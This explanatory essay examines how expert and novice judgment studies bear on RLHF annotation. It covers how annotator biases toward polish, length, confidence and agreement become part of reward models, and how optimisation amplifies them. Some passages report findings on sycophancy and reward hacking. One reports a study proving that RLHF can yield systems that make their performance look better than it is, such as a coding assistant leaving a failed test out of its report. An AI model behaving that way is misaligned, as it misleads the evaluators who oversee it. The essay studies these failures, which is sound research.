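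Bootstrapping can also reduce accuracy. Kaufmann and Wittmann list a study by Grebstein in which ten clinicians estimated IQs from Rorschach results. Models of the clinicians were less accurate than the clinicians by 0.14 to 0.17, and models of five students who did the same task were less accurate than the students by 0.19. Both groups seem to have used helpful information that the linear models missed, though the estimates are rough because there were 10 cues and only 30 patients.

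A reward model fitted to one person's feedback can likewise be steadier than the person, but it inherits their weights.

### What five decades of studies found

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, combined lens model results from 78 papers written between 1954 and 2006. The papers covered 259 environments, meaning a particular task in a particular setting. An average environment had 19 people making 88 judgments each, and the total was almost 320,000 judgments. (The journal version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), has a slightly different set of 249 environments from 86 papers.)

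Mean achievement was 0.55, and matching, consistency and predictability each averaged about 0.8. The models' mean accuracy was 0.64, so replacing people with models of their own judgments would have raised achievement by 0.09 on average. Karelaia and Hogarth calculated this gain from the same cases the researchers had used to fit the models, and they note that a proper test would need new cases.

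Across environments, achievement correlated more strongly with matching (0.77) than with consistency (0.52) or predictability (0.40). Groups with better-matched weights also tended to apply them more consistently (a correlation of 0.42), so judges who are much better at one than the other, like the two nurses, are probably unusual.

Karelaia and Hogarth also sorted the environments by how much expertise the judges had. The averages for novices and experts were:

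| | Novices (200 environments) | Experts (27 environments) |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement (ra) | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Matching (G) | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Predictability (Re) | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Consistency (Rs) | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Correlation of leftovers (C) | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Gain from a model of the judge | 0.11 | 0.01 |

Experts' accuracy (achievement) was lower than novices', but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Their matching was significantly lower, which by itself suggests that their weights were worse. But when Karelaia and Hogarth used a regression to control for predictability and C, expertise had no significant effect on achievement or matching. The only remaining difference was that experts were more consistent.

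Kaufmann and colleagues found much the same in 31 studies, after excluding any in which people received feedback or could learn during the task. Experts' achievement was 0.37 and students' was 0.40. Experts again had lower matching than students (0.57 against 0.69) and higher consistency (0.83 against 0.71). The two meta-analyses share a number of studies, so this confirmation is only partly independent.

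If novices differed from experts only in being less consistent, a developer who replaced novices with experts would mostly be paying for steadier judgments, which they could get more cheaply by averaging the judgments of more novices.

### Why experts may know more than these averages suggest

The experts and novices in these averages were mostly doing different tasks. Most of the novices took part in laboratory experiments, often with only two or three cues and a chance to learn as they went. Every field study had more than three cues. Matching averaged 0.88 in environments with two or three cues and 0.71 in those with more, so facing more cues would by itself have lowered the experts' matching. The experts' outcomes were also harder to predict from the cues, which limits anyone's achievement.

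Very few studies gave experts and novices the same cases. Stewart, Roebber and Bosart did so with weather forecasts, but with only two experts and two students. The four forecasters' achievement averaged 0.96 on temperature, which left little room for expertise to make a difference. On rain and snow, it averaged between 0.71 and 0.74.

The other reason for doubt is the residual term. Putting the group averages into the lens model equation gives about 0.06 for experts, roughly an eighth of their achievement, and about 0.01 for novices. A positive C means that when people departed from their own linear formula, they tended to do so in the right direction. They may have used cues that the researchers hadn't recorded, or combinations of cues that a linear formula can't represent. For instance, a physician who notices that a patient looks grey may correctly judge the patient to be sicker than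 the test results suggest. If the researchers didn't record skin colour, this knowledge adds to C but not to G.

Unrecorded cues probably account for a good part of C. When people had to find or work out the cues themselves, C averaged 0.13, compared with 0.03 when the researchers supplied them. In environments with more than three cues, people who had to find the cues also had higher achievement (0.62 compared with 0.46). Nonlinear patterns are harder to detect, because one person's departures from a formula are mostly noise. *Nonlinear Models of Clinical Judgment* notes that earlier studies found little or no nonlinearity in experts' judgments, and suggests getting around the noise by looking for nonlinear patterns that a whole group of judges share.

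Karelaia and Hogarth's regression treated C as a difference between tasks and held it constant. If experts' extra knowledge consists partly of cues that the researchers left out, holding C constant removes some of the advantage that the regression was supposed to detect. But the gap in C between experts and novices may also be exaggerated, because many experimental papers didn't report C and Karelaia and Hogarth assumed it was 0. That assumption is reasonable when an experimenter generates the outcomes from a linear formula plus random noise. Novices in those experiments had nothing else to discover, so they couldn't show the kind of knowledge that C measures.

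Not every group of experts has good weights. When Kaufmann and colleagues broke their results down by field, weather forecasters had a G of 0.92 and an achievement of 0.65, and teachers predicting how well kindergarten children would read had 0.89 and 0.57. Experts who judged whether people were lying or would become violent had a G of only 0.17 and an achievement of 0.10, despite a consistency of 0.85. Like nurse B, but to a more extreme degree, they seem to have applied the wrong weights consistently.

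The regression figures for this last group should be treated with caution. Three of its four studies had 17 or 19 cues and only 33 or 40 cases. With that many cues and so few cases, a regression would typically fit even random numbers with a correlation of about 0.7, so the estimate of consistency is probably too high and the estimate of matching unreliable. But achievement is calculated without a regression, and at 0.10 it is very low. The contrast with the forecasters fits Kahneman and Klein's conditions for learning, since a polygraph examiner may never find out who lied.

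### Whether novices gain more from bootstrapping

If experts are more consistent and know things that a linear formula leaves out, they should gain less than novices from bootstrapping. Karelaia and Hogarth found an average gain of 0.01 for experts and 0.11 for novices. Less expert judges still gained more when the analysis controlled for task features and the judges' consistency.

Kaufmann and Wittmann, however, concluded that there was no clear evidence that the success of bootstrapping depends on expertise. They analysed 52 tasks from 35 studies, again without feedback or learning, and found that models beat people in 42 of them. The average gain was 0.07 overall, 0.12 for novices (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.20) and 0.03 for experts (−0.07 to 0.10). After they corrected for measurement error and other flaws, using 44 of the tasks, the gain was larger for experts (0.22) than for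 novices (0.17).

The reversal looks like a labelling error. The table with the corrected gains also lists uncorrected ones, of 0.13 for experts and 0.02 for novices, which is nearly the opposite of the main analysis. Kaufmann and colleagues had published the matching, predictability and achievement figures for the same set of tasks three years earlier. Multiplying Kaufmann and colleagues' figures for G and Re and subtracting achievement gives uncorrected gains of 0.02 for experts and 0.13 for students, and corrected gains of 0.17 and 0.22. The later table therefore seems to have its expert and novice columns the wrong way round. (The corrected gains are probably too large for both groups, because the calculation subtracts people's uncorrected accuracy from the models' corrected accuracy.)

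With the columns in the correct order, novices gain more in both meta-analyses. The difference is still uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap and few studies compared the two groups directly. These averages also can't show whether a model of a novice is better than an expert on the same task, however large the novices' gain.

### Correcting the weights

Correcting wrong weights requires information that the judge doesn't have. When a researcher knows the outcomes for enough cases, the simplest remedy is to fit the weights to those outcomes, without the judge. Dawes reports in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that formulas fitted this way outperform clinicians' intuition when both the cues and the outcome are numbers, such as test scores and college grades.

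Another option is to teach the judge. Karelaia and Hogarth compared three kinds of feedback in studies where people practised a task, typically for about 100 trials. Outcome feedback means telling people the right answer after each judgment. Cognitive feedback means telling them what weights they have been using, and task information means telling them how the cues relate to the outcome. The measure of improvement was G · Rs, which combines matching and consistency. It rose by 0.35 with task information, 0.25 with cognitive feedback, 0.17 with outcome feedback and 0.28 with no feedback. The people who got task information started from a lower level and had more room to improve, so these raw figures aren't a fair comparison. After adjusting for starting levels and other differences between the studies, Karelaia and Hogarth found that task information helped and found no evidence that the other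 two did.

This is consistent with Kahneman and Klein, who described years of practice in regular environments. In a short experiment with several cues and an unpredictable outcome, being told the right answer to one case reveals little about which cue to trust, because a good judgment can turn out wrong by chance.

For annotators who overrate long answers, outcome feedback would mean marking individual votes as wrong, and cognitive feedback would mean telling them that they favour length. Task information would mean showing them how weakly length relates to accuracy across many checked answers. To show this, a developer must first check the answers against something other than the annotators' votes.

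## What a reward model learns from novice errors

Developers seldom have a set of verified answers to compare votes with, so they usually train the reward model on whatever the annotators chose. Some of the annotators' mistakes cancel out during training, and others become part of the reward.

### A pool of experts and novices

Suppose annotators compare two answers to the same question. Answer A is correct but plain, and answer B is polished but wrong. If the features are correctness and polish, A is (1, 0) and B is (0, 1). As in the example of advice about a cold, an expert with weights (2, 0.5) picks A with probability 0.82, while a novice who overvalues polish, with weights (0.5, 1.5), picks it with probability 0.27.

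If experts supply one label in five, the share of votes for A is

0.2 × 0.818 + 0.8 × 0.269 = 0.38

Developers usually fit a reward model by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues set out in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Each vote adds −log(p) to the loss, where p is the model's probability for the annotator's choice. Raising A's reward relative to B's lowers the loss from votes for A and raises the loss from votes for B, so the total loss is lowest when the model's probability for A equals A's share of the votes. If A is the correct answer but gets only 38% of the votes, the model learns a reward for B that is about 0.5 higher than its reward for A.

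More votes from this pool make the result worse. A would still win a majority by luck about 20% of the time with 11 votes, but less than 1% of the time with 101.

Experts would have to supply about 42% of the labels for A to be chosen half the time. Less than half is enough because experts favor A more strongly than novices favor the alternative. Experts' probability of picking A is 0.32 above one half, while novices' is only 0.23 below it.

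A developer could easily miss this problem. Suppose the same pool also judges pairs that differ only in correctness and pairs that differ only in polish, with each kind of pair equally common. The fitted weights are about 0.74 for correctness and 1.24 for polish. Because both are positive, the model scores a correct answer above an equally polished wrong one, and it errs only when the wrong answer is more polished.

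### Votes from inconsistent novices

Now replace the novices with people who have the expert's ratio of weights but apply them erratically. Their weights are (0.2, 0.05), which is the same as having the expert's weights with a beta of 0.1. They pick A with probability 0.54, and the share of votes for A becomes

0.2 × 0.818 + 0.8 × 0.537 = 0.59

With 11 votes from the pool of experts and novices, A wins a majority about 74% of the time, and with 101 votes about 97%. Even without the experts, 1,001 votes from these novices would favour A about 99% of the time. A stays ahead although the novices' inconsistency shrinks the fitted gap from 1.5 for experts alone to 0.38 for the pool.

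Real reward models also tolerate a lot of random error. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports an experiment that replaced growing shares of the training labels with random ones. The researchers then tested the models on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. Accuracy was 80.4% with a quarter of the labels random, 75.7% with half, and 72.2% with three quarters. It fell to 53.2%, close to guessing, only when every label was random. Accuracy dropped more on the harder chat comparisons, from 67.8% with a quarter of the labels random to 54.8% with three quarters.

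If annotators flip every label with the same known probability e, a developer can even undo the flips. When a share P of people truly prefer A, the observed share is (1 − e) · P + e · (1 − P), so

P = (observed share − e) / (1 − 2e)

For example, flipping 20% of labels turns an 82% preference into 69%, and the correction formula turns 69% back into 82%. When half the labels are flipped (e = 0.5), the denominator is zero because the labels contain no information. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of this correction for direct preference optimisation.

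This correction doesn't work for novices who overvalue polish, because their error rate depends on which answer is polished. They choose wrongly 12% of the time when the correct answer is the polished one and 73% of the time when it is the plain one. In an equal mix of such pairs, they are wrong about 43% of the time, which can be mistaken for carelessness.

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much it matters which labels are wrong. They trained simulated robots from comparisons of movements, made a fixed share of the labels wrong, and used a learning method designed to filter out random errors. With 30% of labels wrong, a running robot earned an average reward of 473 when the errors were random, but 182 when they fell on the pairs where the reward model's predictions were least certain. With 40% wrong,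 the average reward was 309 for random errors and 2 for errors on the least certain pairs.

Errors can also do less harm than their number suggests. In a pole-balancing task, a small vision-language model (an AI model that takes images and text) supplied the comparisons and got 46% of them wrong. The system trained on its choices scored −201, while one trained with the same rate of random errors scored −2,237. The vision-language model had mostly confused nearly identical images, and choosing the slightly worse of two similar positions adds little error to a reward model. An annotator's overall error rate is clearly a poor guide to the damage, although results varied a good deal between robots and between runs, and all the errors were simulated or came from AI models.

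### When a cue is missing

In ordinary linear regression, leaving out a cue changes the weights of the cues that remain:

observed weight = true weight + association × missing cue's weight

The association is how much the missing cue rises, on average, when the remaining cue rises by one unit. Suppose every pair has one correct and one wrong answer, and one of the two is polished while the other is plain. If the polished answer is the correct one in 70% of pairs, the association is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. With the expert's weights, a regression that includes only polish would give it a weight of 0.5 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.3, of which 0.8 comes from correctness.

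A novice who cares about correctness as much as the expert does but can't check it is in the same position as the regression. Polish is the only evidence available, so a sensible novice who knew about the 70% would give it a weight of 1.3 and pick the correct answer A over B only 21% of the time. This novice is careful, has no special fondness for polish, and favours the right answer in most pairs. But their votes depend only on polish, so a reward model fitted to them would give correctness no weight, even if it could detect correctness perfectly.

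For pairwise choices, the formula is only approximate. If a developer fitted a Bradley-Terry model with polish as its only cue to the expert's choices in these pairs, the weight on polish would be 0.86, whereas the formula gives 1.3. The missing cue makes the expert look less consistent, which pulls the fitted weight toward zero. Even when the two cues are unrelated, the fitted weight is 0.21, whereas the formula gives 0.5. So the formula predicts the direction of a weight's shift better than its size.

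The result can be worse than a preference for polish if the AI system affects what people see. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) modelled evaluators who see only part of a system's behaviour and base their choices on what they believe about the rest. They proved that under certain conditions RLHF always produces a system that makes its performance look better than it is, takes extra steps to impress evaluators, or both. For instance, a coding assistant would win votes from people who read only its report by leaving out a failed test.

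### Surface cues in reward models

By 2024, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues had found in existing preference data that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* describes reward models that often give too much weight to length or agreement with the user and too little to factual correctness.

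Length is hard to separate from quality because longer answers often contain more information. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) separates the preference for long answers into the amount of information they carry and a desirability that is independent of length. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), like *MedArena*, adds length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry model, using votes from a French site where people compare chatbots. But this adjusts only for the cues the researchers measured, and if longer answers are more informative, it may also remove some of the credit they earn for quality.

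*Patterning in Practice* (2026) provides one of the more direct recent measurements. It uses a benchmark with easy pairs, in which the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and hard pairs, in which the wrong answer does. The hard pairs are therefore much like A and B. An ordinary reward model chose correctly on 87.6% of the easy pairs but only 42.0% of the hard ones, which is worse than chance.

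The researchers then reweighted the training data to reduce the bias. Accuracy rose to 54.3% on the hard pairs and fell to 74.0% on the easy ones. When they reweighted by length alone, they got 72.0% on the hard pairs but only 46.3% on the easy ones, which mostly replaced a bias for elaborate answers with a bias against them. (The length-only result comes from a single run.)

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found a similar overcorrection when they tested five reward models. For each school mathematics problem, they prepared a wrong answer, a short correct answer and a correct answer padded to more than twice the length. An older model favoured the padded answers. Developers of several newer models had curated the data to remove this preference for length, and those models penalised padding so much that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long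 correct one.

All five models also rewarded confidence. Putting "I'm not entirely sure" in front of correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%, and the models scored confident wrong answers above hesitant wrong ones.

To test for agreement with the user, Fein and colleagues kept only questions that a reward model got right when the user expressed no opinion. They then had the user suggest a wrong answer, and the models favored it between 24% and 63% of the time. The researchers could reduce the length and confidence biases by removing a single direction from the model's internal representation. This didn't work for agreement, because it also made the models less likely to favor the user's answer when it was right.

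These measurements show which cues ended up in the reward, but not that novices put them there. Developers train many current reward models partly on AI judgments, and AI judges have similar habits. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model to the preferences of an AI model that was following written principles against flattering users. The fitted weight on flattery was still positive. (The developer could have required it to be zero or negative, but only because flattery was one of the listed features.)

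Disagreement among annotators may also lead reward models to learn superficial patterns. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that reward models trained on a mix of pairs with opposite preferences tended to learn patterns such as text format, plausibly because the opposing preferences cancel out on content and only format still predicts the choice. If so, adding experts who disagree with novices could at first make a reward model more superficial.

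### How optimisation enlarges a small error

A reward gap of 0.5 corresponds to a fairly mild preference, with 62% of votes going to B. Training can turn it into a system that nearly always produces answers like B. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the standard result for RLHF with a penalty for drifting from the original model. If training finds the best possible trade-off between reward and drift, then

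new probability ∝ old probability × exp(k · r)

Here r is the reward and k is the strength of optimisation, which rises as the developer weakens the penalty. The symbol ∝ means that the results must be rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose the original system gives answers like A 80% of the time and answers like B 20% of the time. The odds in favour of A are 4 to 1, and training multiplies them by exp(−0.5k). A's share falls to 71% at k = 1, 25% at k = 5 and 3% at k = 10. The error in the reward is the same size in each case, but its effect on the odds grows exponentially with k. The inconsistent novices' pool had a gap of 0.38 in favour of A, so optimising at k = 5 would raise A's share to 96%.

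Developers can also leave the system as it is, have it write N answers each time, and return the one with the highest reward. If a fifth of its answers are like B, at least one such answer will appear 59% of the time in four attempts and 97% of the time in sixteen. In all of those cases, this method returns an answer like B whether the gap in reward is 0.5 or 0.005, so the size of the error doesn't matter once it is large enough to reverse the order.

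Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the replies that agreed had the higher average score. When they then generated N new replies and selected the highest-scoring one, increasing N made the selected replies more sycophantic on those questions and less so on the others.

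The change in behaviour also depends on the original system. If it gave answers like B only one time in a thousand, optimising at k = 5 would raise that to about 1%. Mistaken votes therefore have fairly little effect on questions where the system already gives the right answer almost every time, and probably do most of their damage on questions where its answers vary.

Optimisation also breaks the associations that made surface cues useful. Polish was evidence of correctness when 70% of the polished answers were correct. Once training has made every answer polished, polish no longer helps distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, but the reward model still rewards it. A similar problem arose before RLHF, when researchers trained text generators to share more words with a reference text. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) reports that the generators learned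 to produce disfluent text that scored well.

Penalising one surface cue may lead a model to exploit another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a penalty on length. Its answers got shorter, but they also became more confident, and it got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Without the penalty, its confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels. Length and confidence are both imperfect signs of quality, so when length was penalised, the model could still raise its score by sounding sure.

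Lamparth and colleagues also proved that no test on a fixed set of answers can show whether a correction removed a bias or moved it to another cue. To find out, a developer has to examine what the system produces after optimising against the corrected reward, and track several biases at once. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough evidence to show the bias was gone.

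### When errors average out

Annotation errors don't always average out over enough data. As votes on a pair of answers accumulate, the share for answer A approaches the average probability that people in the pool pick A, even if A is the worse answer. The majority vote on a single comparison therefore becomes reliable if the votes are independent and the average annotator is more likely than not to pick the better answer.

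For a reward model, the second condition, being right more than half the time, must hold for every type of comparison that matters, not just overall. The novices who overvalue polish are right on about 57% of an equal mix of pairs, which is better than chance, but they would still teach the model to prefer B. If the developer wants the correct size of the weights as well as the correct winner, the error rate must also be known or small, because even purely random errors shrink the weights.

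Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that stressful annotation work could shift what people prefer, for example toward more emotional answers. Such shifts average out if they are independent and centred on each person's normal judgment, but if stress usually pushes people in one direction, the shift remains however many people vote, even if they don't influence each other. The researchers haven't yet tested whether stress has this effect, but the same reasoning applies to any habit that annotators share.

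A large pool also gives less information than its size suggests when people's errors are correlated. If any two people's errors on a comparison have a correlation of 0.1, 100 votes give about as much precision as 9 independent ones (100 / (1 + 99 × 0.1)).

Statisticians separate error into squared bias, which stays the same however many labels there are, and variance, which shrinks as labels accumulate. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction to decide how far to rely on plentiful labels from an AI model when human labels are scarce. The same reasoning applies to plentiful novices and scarce experts. Suppose a developer wants to estimate the share of experts who prefer A, which is 0.82. A single expert vote gives an estimate of either 0 or 1, with an expected squared error of 0.82 × 0.18, or about 0.15. An unlimited number of votes from novices who overvalue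 polish gives 0.27, with a squared error of about 0.30, so by this measure the single expert vote is the better estimate.

### Adjusting for hard comparisons

Novices overvalue polish more in some comparisons than in others. They may recognise a wrong date or a sum that doesn't add up, and go by style only when they can't follow the content. Reliability-aware preference learning tries to use this variation. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, which also described reward models overvaluing length, proposes adjusting the Bradley-Terry rule for how likely an annotator's choice is to match what they really value. In the simplest version, each comparison gets its own beta, which is lower when the comparison is harder to judge.

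Suppose half of the comparisons are easy to check, and novices pick the correct answer on these 82% of the time, as experts do. On the hard half, they judge by polish and pick the correct answer 27% of the time. A reward model that treats all comparisons alike is fitted to the overall rate of 54%, which gives a reward gap of 0.17 between correct and incorrect answers, compared with 1.5 for experts. If beta, the assumed reliability of the votes, is set to 1 for the easy comparisons and 0.1 for the hard ones, the same votes give a gap of about 1.33, because the model treats votes on the hard comparisons as nearly random and learns little from them. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* reports that its adjustment produced models that put more weight on factuality than those trained with existing methods.

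The adjustment requires some comparisons that novices can judge. If every comparison were hard, a positive beta could change the size of the novices' preference for B, the wrong answer, but could not reverse it. For example, dividing by a beta of 0.1 would widen a gap of 1 to a gap of 10.

Xu, Ye and colleagues' flipping-aware version of direct preference optimisation can treat a vote as evidence for the opposite preference. It assumes that an annotator first forms a preference, which outside factors then flip with a probability that varies by comparison. A flip probability of 86% would turn the experts' preferences into the novices' votes on A and B. But someone who prefers A and flips 86% of the time makes the same choices as someone who prefers B, so we can't tell from this pair's votes alone which description is right.

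Other methods also need outside knowledge or assumptions. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* proposes modelling evaluators' false beliefs about a system's behaviour and using that model to interpret their feedback, which requires some idea of what those beliefs are. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates each annotator's reliability together with the true preferences. If most annotators make the same error, this method could wrongly rate the experts as unreliable.

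Difficulty is also hard to measure. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that complex or ambiguous prompts draw more disagreement. Disagreement won't identify every hard comparison, though, because novices who all judge by polish will agree with one another and may find the choice easy. To find the comparisons that mislead novices, a developer has to check their votes against the judgments of people who can verify the answers.

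## How experts and lay people judge the output of language models

Researchers have had trained and untrained people judge the same texts in several fields, including fiction, medicine and counselling. The two groups often disagree, but the untrained people aren't always wrong. A patient who overlooks a dangerous dose in a text has made a mistake, whereas a reader who prefers plain sentences to ornate ones may just have different taste. A developer who "corrects" that preference is replacing one taste with another.

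### Trained and general readers of fiction

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to imitate 50 well-known authors, such as Margaret Atwood and Haruki Murakami, in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all 2024 models that are now several generations old, did the same task. Writers and models got identical instructions, with 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a summary of the content to write. This produced 150 pairs of passages, each with one human and one AI version of the same content.

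Two groups of readers then compared the passages without knowing who had written them. The trained readers were the 28 writers, none of whom judged their own work. The general readers were 516 college-educated people from an online research platform. One question was which passage was better written. The other was which was closer to the author's style, and for this one readers also saw a real passage by the author. Three trained readers and about 20 general readers judged each pair on each question. With a second set of 90 pairs, this gave 10,920 judgments. The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance.

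On writing quality, the odds ratio was 0.13 for trained readers and 1.82 for general readers, where a number above 1 favours the AI. These figures are easy to misread. The study divides the odds of choosing an AI passage by the odds of choosing a human one, and in a choice between two passages the second number is just the first turned upside down. The odds ratio is therefore a square:

odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

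An odds ratio of 0.13 means that trained readers chose the AI passage about 27% of the time, whereas ordinary odds of 0.13 would mean 12%. General readers chose it about 57% of the time. On style, trained readers chose the AI passage about 29% of the time (odds ratio 0.16), and general readers chose it about 51% of the time (odds ratio 1.06), which is no detectable preference.

If a developer pooled all the quality judgments, the AI passages would win about 53% of them, because trained readers supplied only 14%. A reward model fitted to that pool would score the AI prose above the human prose. The two would tie if trained readers had supplied about 24% of the judgments.

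The trained readers also agreed with one another far more than the general readers did. Their kappa on quality was 0.41, compared with 0.08, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. Combined with the shares above, these values imply that two trained readers chose the same passage about 77% of the time and two general readers about 55%.

Low agreement could come from careless readers or from careful readers who like different things. Nobody judged the same pair twice, so the choices don't fully show which explanation is right. But if the general readers had only been careless, they would have chosen the AI prose about 50% of the time, and they chose it clearly more often. The trained readers may also have tried harder, since they earned at least $75 for ten comparisons while general readers earned about $15 an hour.

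### Clichés and fine-tuning

Clichés were part of what the trained readers disliked. Chakrabarty and colleagues ran the passages through Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, which recognised 97% of the AI passages. Trained readers chose a passage less often the more AI-like Pangram rated it, while general readers showed no such tendency. Cliché density accounted for 16.4% of the link between Pangram's score and trained readers' choices, and three stylistic features together accounted for 25.4%. The remaining three-quarters or so was due to something the researchers hadn't measured.

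For the second set of pairs, the researchers bought the complete works of 30 living authors and fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on each author's books. Pangram flagged only 3% of the new passages as AI writing. The share of the link that clichés explained fell to 1.3%, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Trained readers now preferred the AI, choosing its passages about 58% of the time on quality (odds ratio 1.87) and 74% on style (8.16). General readers moved further toward the AI, choosing its passages 70% of the time on quality (odds ratio 5.42) and 80% on style (16.65). Trained readers' agreement on quality rose to 0.67, so their reversal doesn't seem to come from confusion.

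This could have happened without any change in how the trained readers weighed different qualities of the writing. They had been penalising particular habits of AI writing, and fine-tuning removed many of those habits. The 27% figure therefore describes how trained readers judged prompted prose from 2024, and it may not hold for newer models. The trained readers also came from the same kind of programme as the people who wrote the human passages, and may have shared their tastes.

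*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, January 2026) is a follow-up that looks at the reasons readers gave. The same 28 writers served as expert judges, alongside 131 lay judges, and a majority vote of three experts or five lay people decided each pair. Experts favoured the human passage in 82.7% of pairs when the AI was prompted, but favoured the AI passage in 62.2% after it was fine-tuned. Lay judges favoured the AI passage in both cases, in 56% and 68.9% of pairs respectively. Majority votes usually make a preference look stronger than it is among individuals. The study is not an independent replication because it used the same experts and task.

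Lay judges mostly praised passages that flowed well, were organised, or were easy to follow. Experts wrote longer explanations (126 words on average, compared with 79) and discussed the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives, imagery and sentence rhythm. In one pair of passages, a man called Kant sends a defensive email to his family, friends and coworkers. An expert liked the second passage because its odd voice and internet slang showed what sort of person Kant was. A lay judge also noticed the conversational voice but counted it against the passage. This judge found the passage hard to grasp, had to reread it, and preferred the simple language of the first.

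### Estimating a reader's weights

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, tried to measure how much weight individual readers give to different features of a story. They wanted to know why some studies find that readers prefer AI stories and others find the reverse. They combined five public datasets, in which 101 annotators judged 1,471 stories by people and AI models. They then used software to measure 17 features of each story, including sentence length, reading difficulty, and how much the emotional tone varied.

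For each reader, the researchers took every pair of stories that the reader had scored differently and subtracted one story's features from the other's. They trained a model to predict the preferred story from these differences. They tried logistic regression, which is the same as a linear Bradley-Terry model when applied to the differences, but a Random Forest predicted preferences better, perhaps because readers respond to combinations of features. A Random Forest consists of many decision trees, each of which sorts the pairs through a series of yes-or-no tests on the features, and its prediction is the most common answer among the trees.

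A feature's importance measures how much the questions about it help the trees separate preferred stories from rejected ones. Marco and colleagues used each reader's list of importances in place of weights. A clustering program then divided the readers into two groups without information about their expertise.

Most lay readers fell into a group whose choices depended on sentence complexity, vocabulary and readability. Most critics and professional writers fell into a second group, whose choices depended on the range of themes, sentence rhythm, rhetorical devices and emotional tone. Creative-writing students were split between the two groups.

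An importance score, however, doesn't show whether a reader likes or dislikes a feature. A reader with a weight of 2 on sentence length and a reader with a weight of −2 would get the same importance score and could be put in the same group, even though they disagree about every pair that differs only in length. Marco and colleagues inferred the direction by looking at whether a group tended to favour the human or the AI stories, and which of the two had higher values of the feature. But human and AI stories differ in many ways at once, so this can't show which difference the readers cared about.

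The inference that lay readers favoured a richer vocabulary also rests on impossible numbers. The AI-written film synopses they liked had a reported average diversity score of −239, compared with −646 for the human-written ones. The score is a word count divided by a number of text segments, so it can't be negative.

The bigger problem is that lay readers and experts read different stories. Business students read film synopses of about 80 words, and crowd workers read stories that mostly came from much older models. One group of experts read 600-word synopses by the novelist Patricio Pron and by GPT-4, and another read stories from *The New Yorker* alongside AI stories with the same plots. The *New Yorker* stories contained more than ten kinds of rhetorical device on average. The short synopses by human writers contained fewer than two, so rhetorical devices can't have had much effect on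 how anyone ranked the synopses.

The business students preferred AI texts 57.6% of the time, and the experts who read *New Yorker* stories preferred them 2.2% of the time. Expertise may not explain all of this difference, because the experts also compared the AI texts with much better human writing. The study by Chakrabarty and colleagues is stronger evidence that training changes what readers prefer, because both groups judged the same passages.

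### Medical and legal answers

In medicine, people with different amounts of experience sometimes reach the same verdict for different reasons. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* reports how beginner, advanced and expert evaluators compared physicians' and ChatGPT's answers to 70 questions about drug treatment. They preferred the physician's answer in 69, 68 and 70 cases respectively, but found factual errors in 32, 23 and 39 of ChatGPT's answers. A reward model trained on these preferences would have learned almost the same thing from all three levels, although the evaluators disagreed about which answers were wrong.

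The number of errors found didn't rise steadily with experience, and each answer received only one verdict per experience level, so some of the difference may reflect individual reviewers' habits. Expert review also found errors in 12 of the physicians' own answers, compared with four for beginner review.

Patients and physicians can disagree about how accurate an answer is. In *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education*, a study on inflammatory bowel disease, physicians rated doctors' answers as more accurate than ChatGPT's, while patients rated ChatGPT's as slightly more accurate. Both groups found ChatGPT's answers more complete, and neither saw a significant difference in overall quality. Patients who can't check an answer may take completeness as a sign of accuracy, much as novices may rely on polish. The study didn't test this explanation, but it shows that asking only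 about overall quality can hide a disagreement about accuracy.

Patients don't always rate chatbots so favourably. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, a panel of patients rated chatbot and physician replies to messages from people with cancer. They trusted both about equally for general education. For medical decisions, they rated the chatbot's replies "slightly trustworthy" or lower 49% of the time, compared with 7% for the physicians' replies. They also found the chatbot's replies about decisions less complete, a flaw people can often notice without medical training.

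Experts can be misled by surface cues too, at least at first. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) describes AI models that wrote legal judgments for the entrance exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. The examiners gave every model zero points for its use of legal provisions but praised the style and language. They admitted that the judgments had at first seemed legally valid. Their training let them check the provisions, but an expert who had only skimmed the text might have judged it as a lay person would.

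### Emotional support

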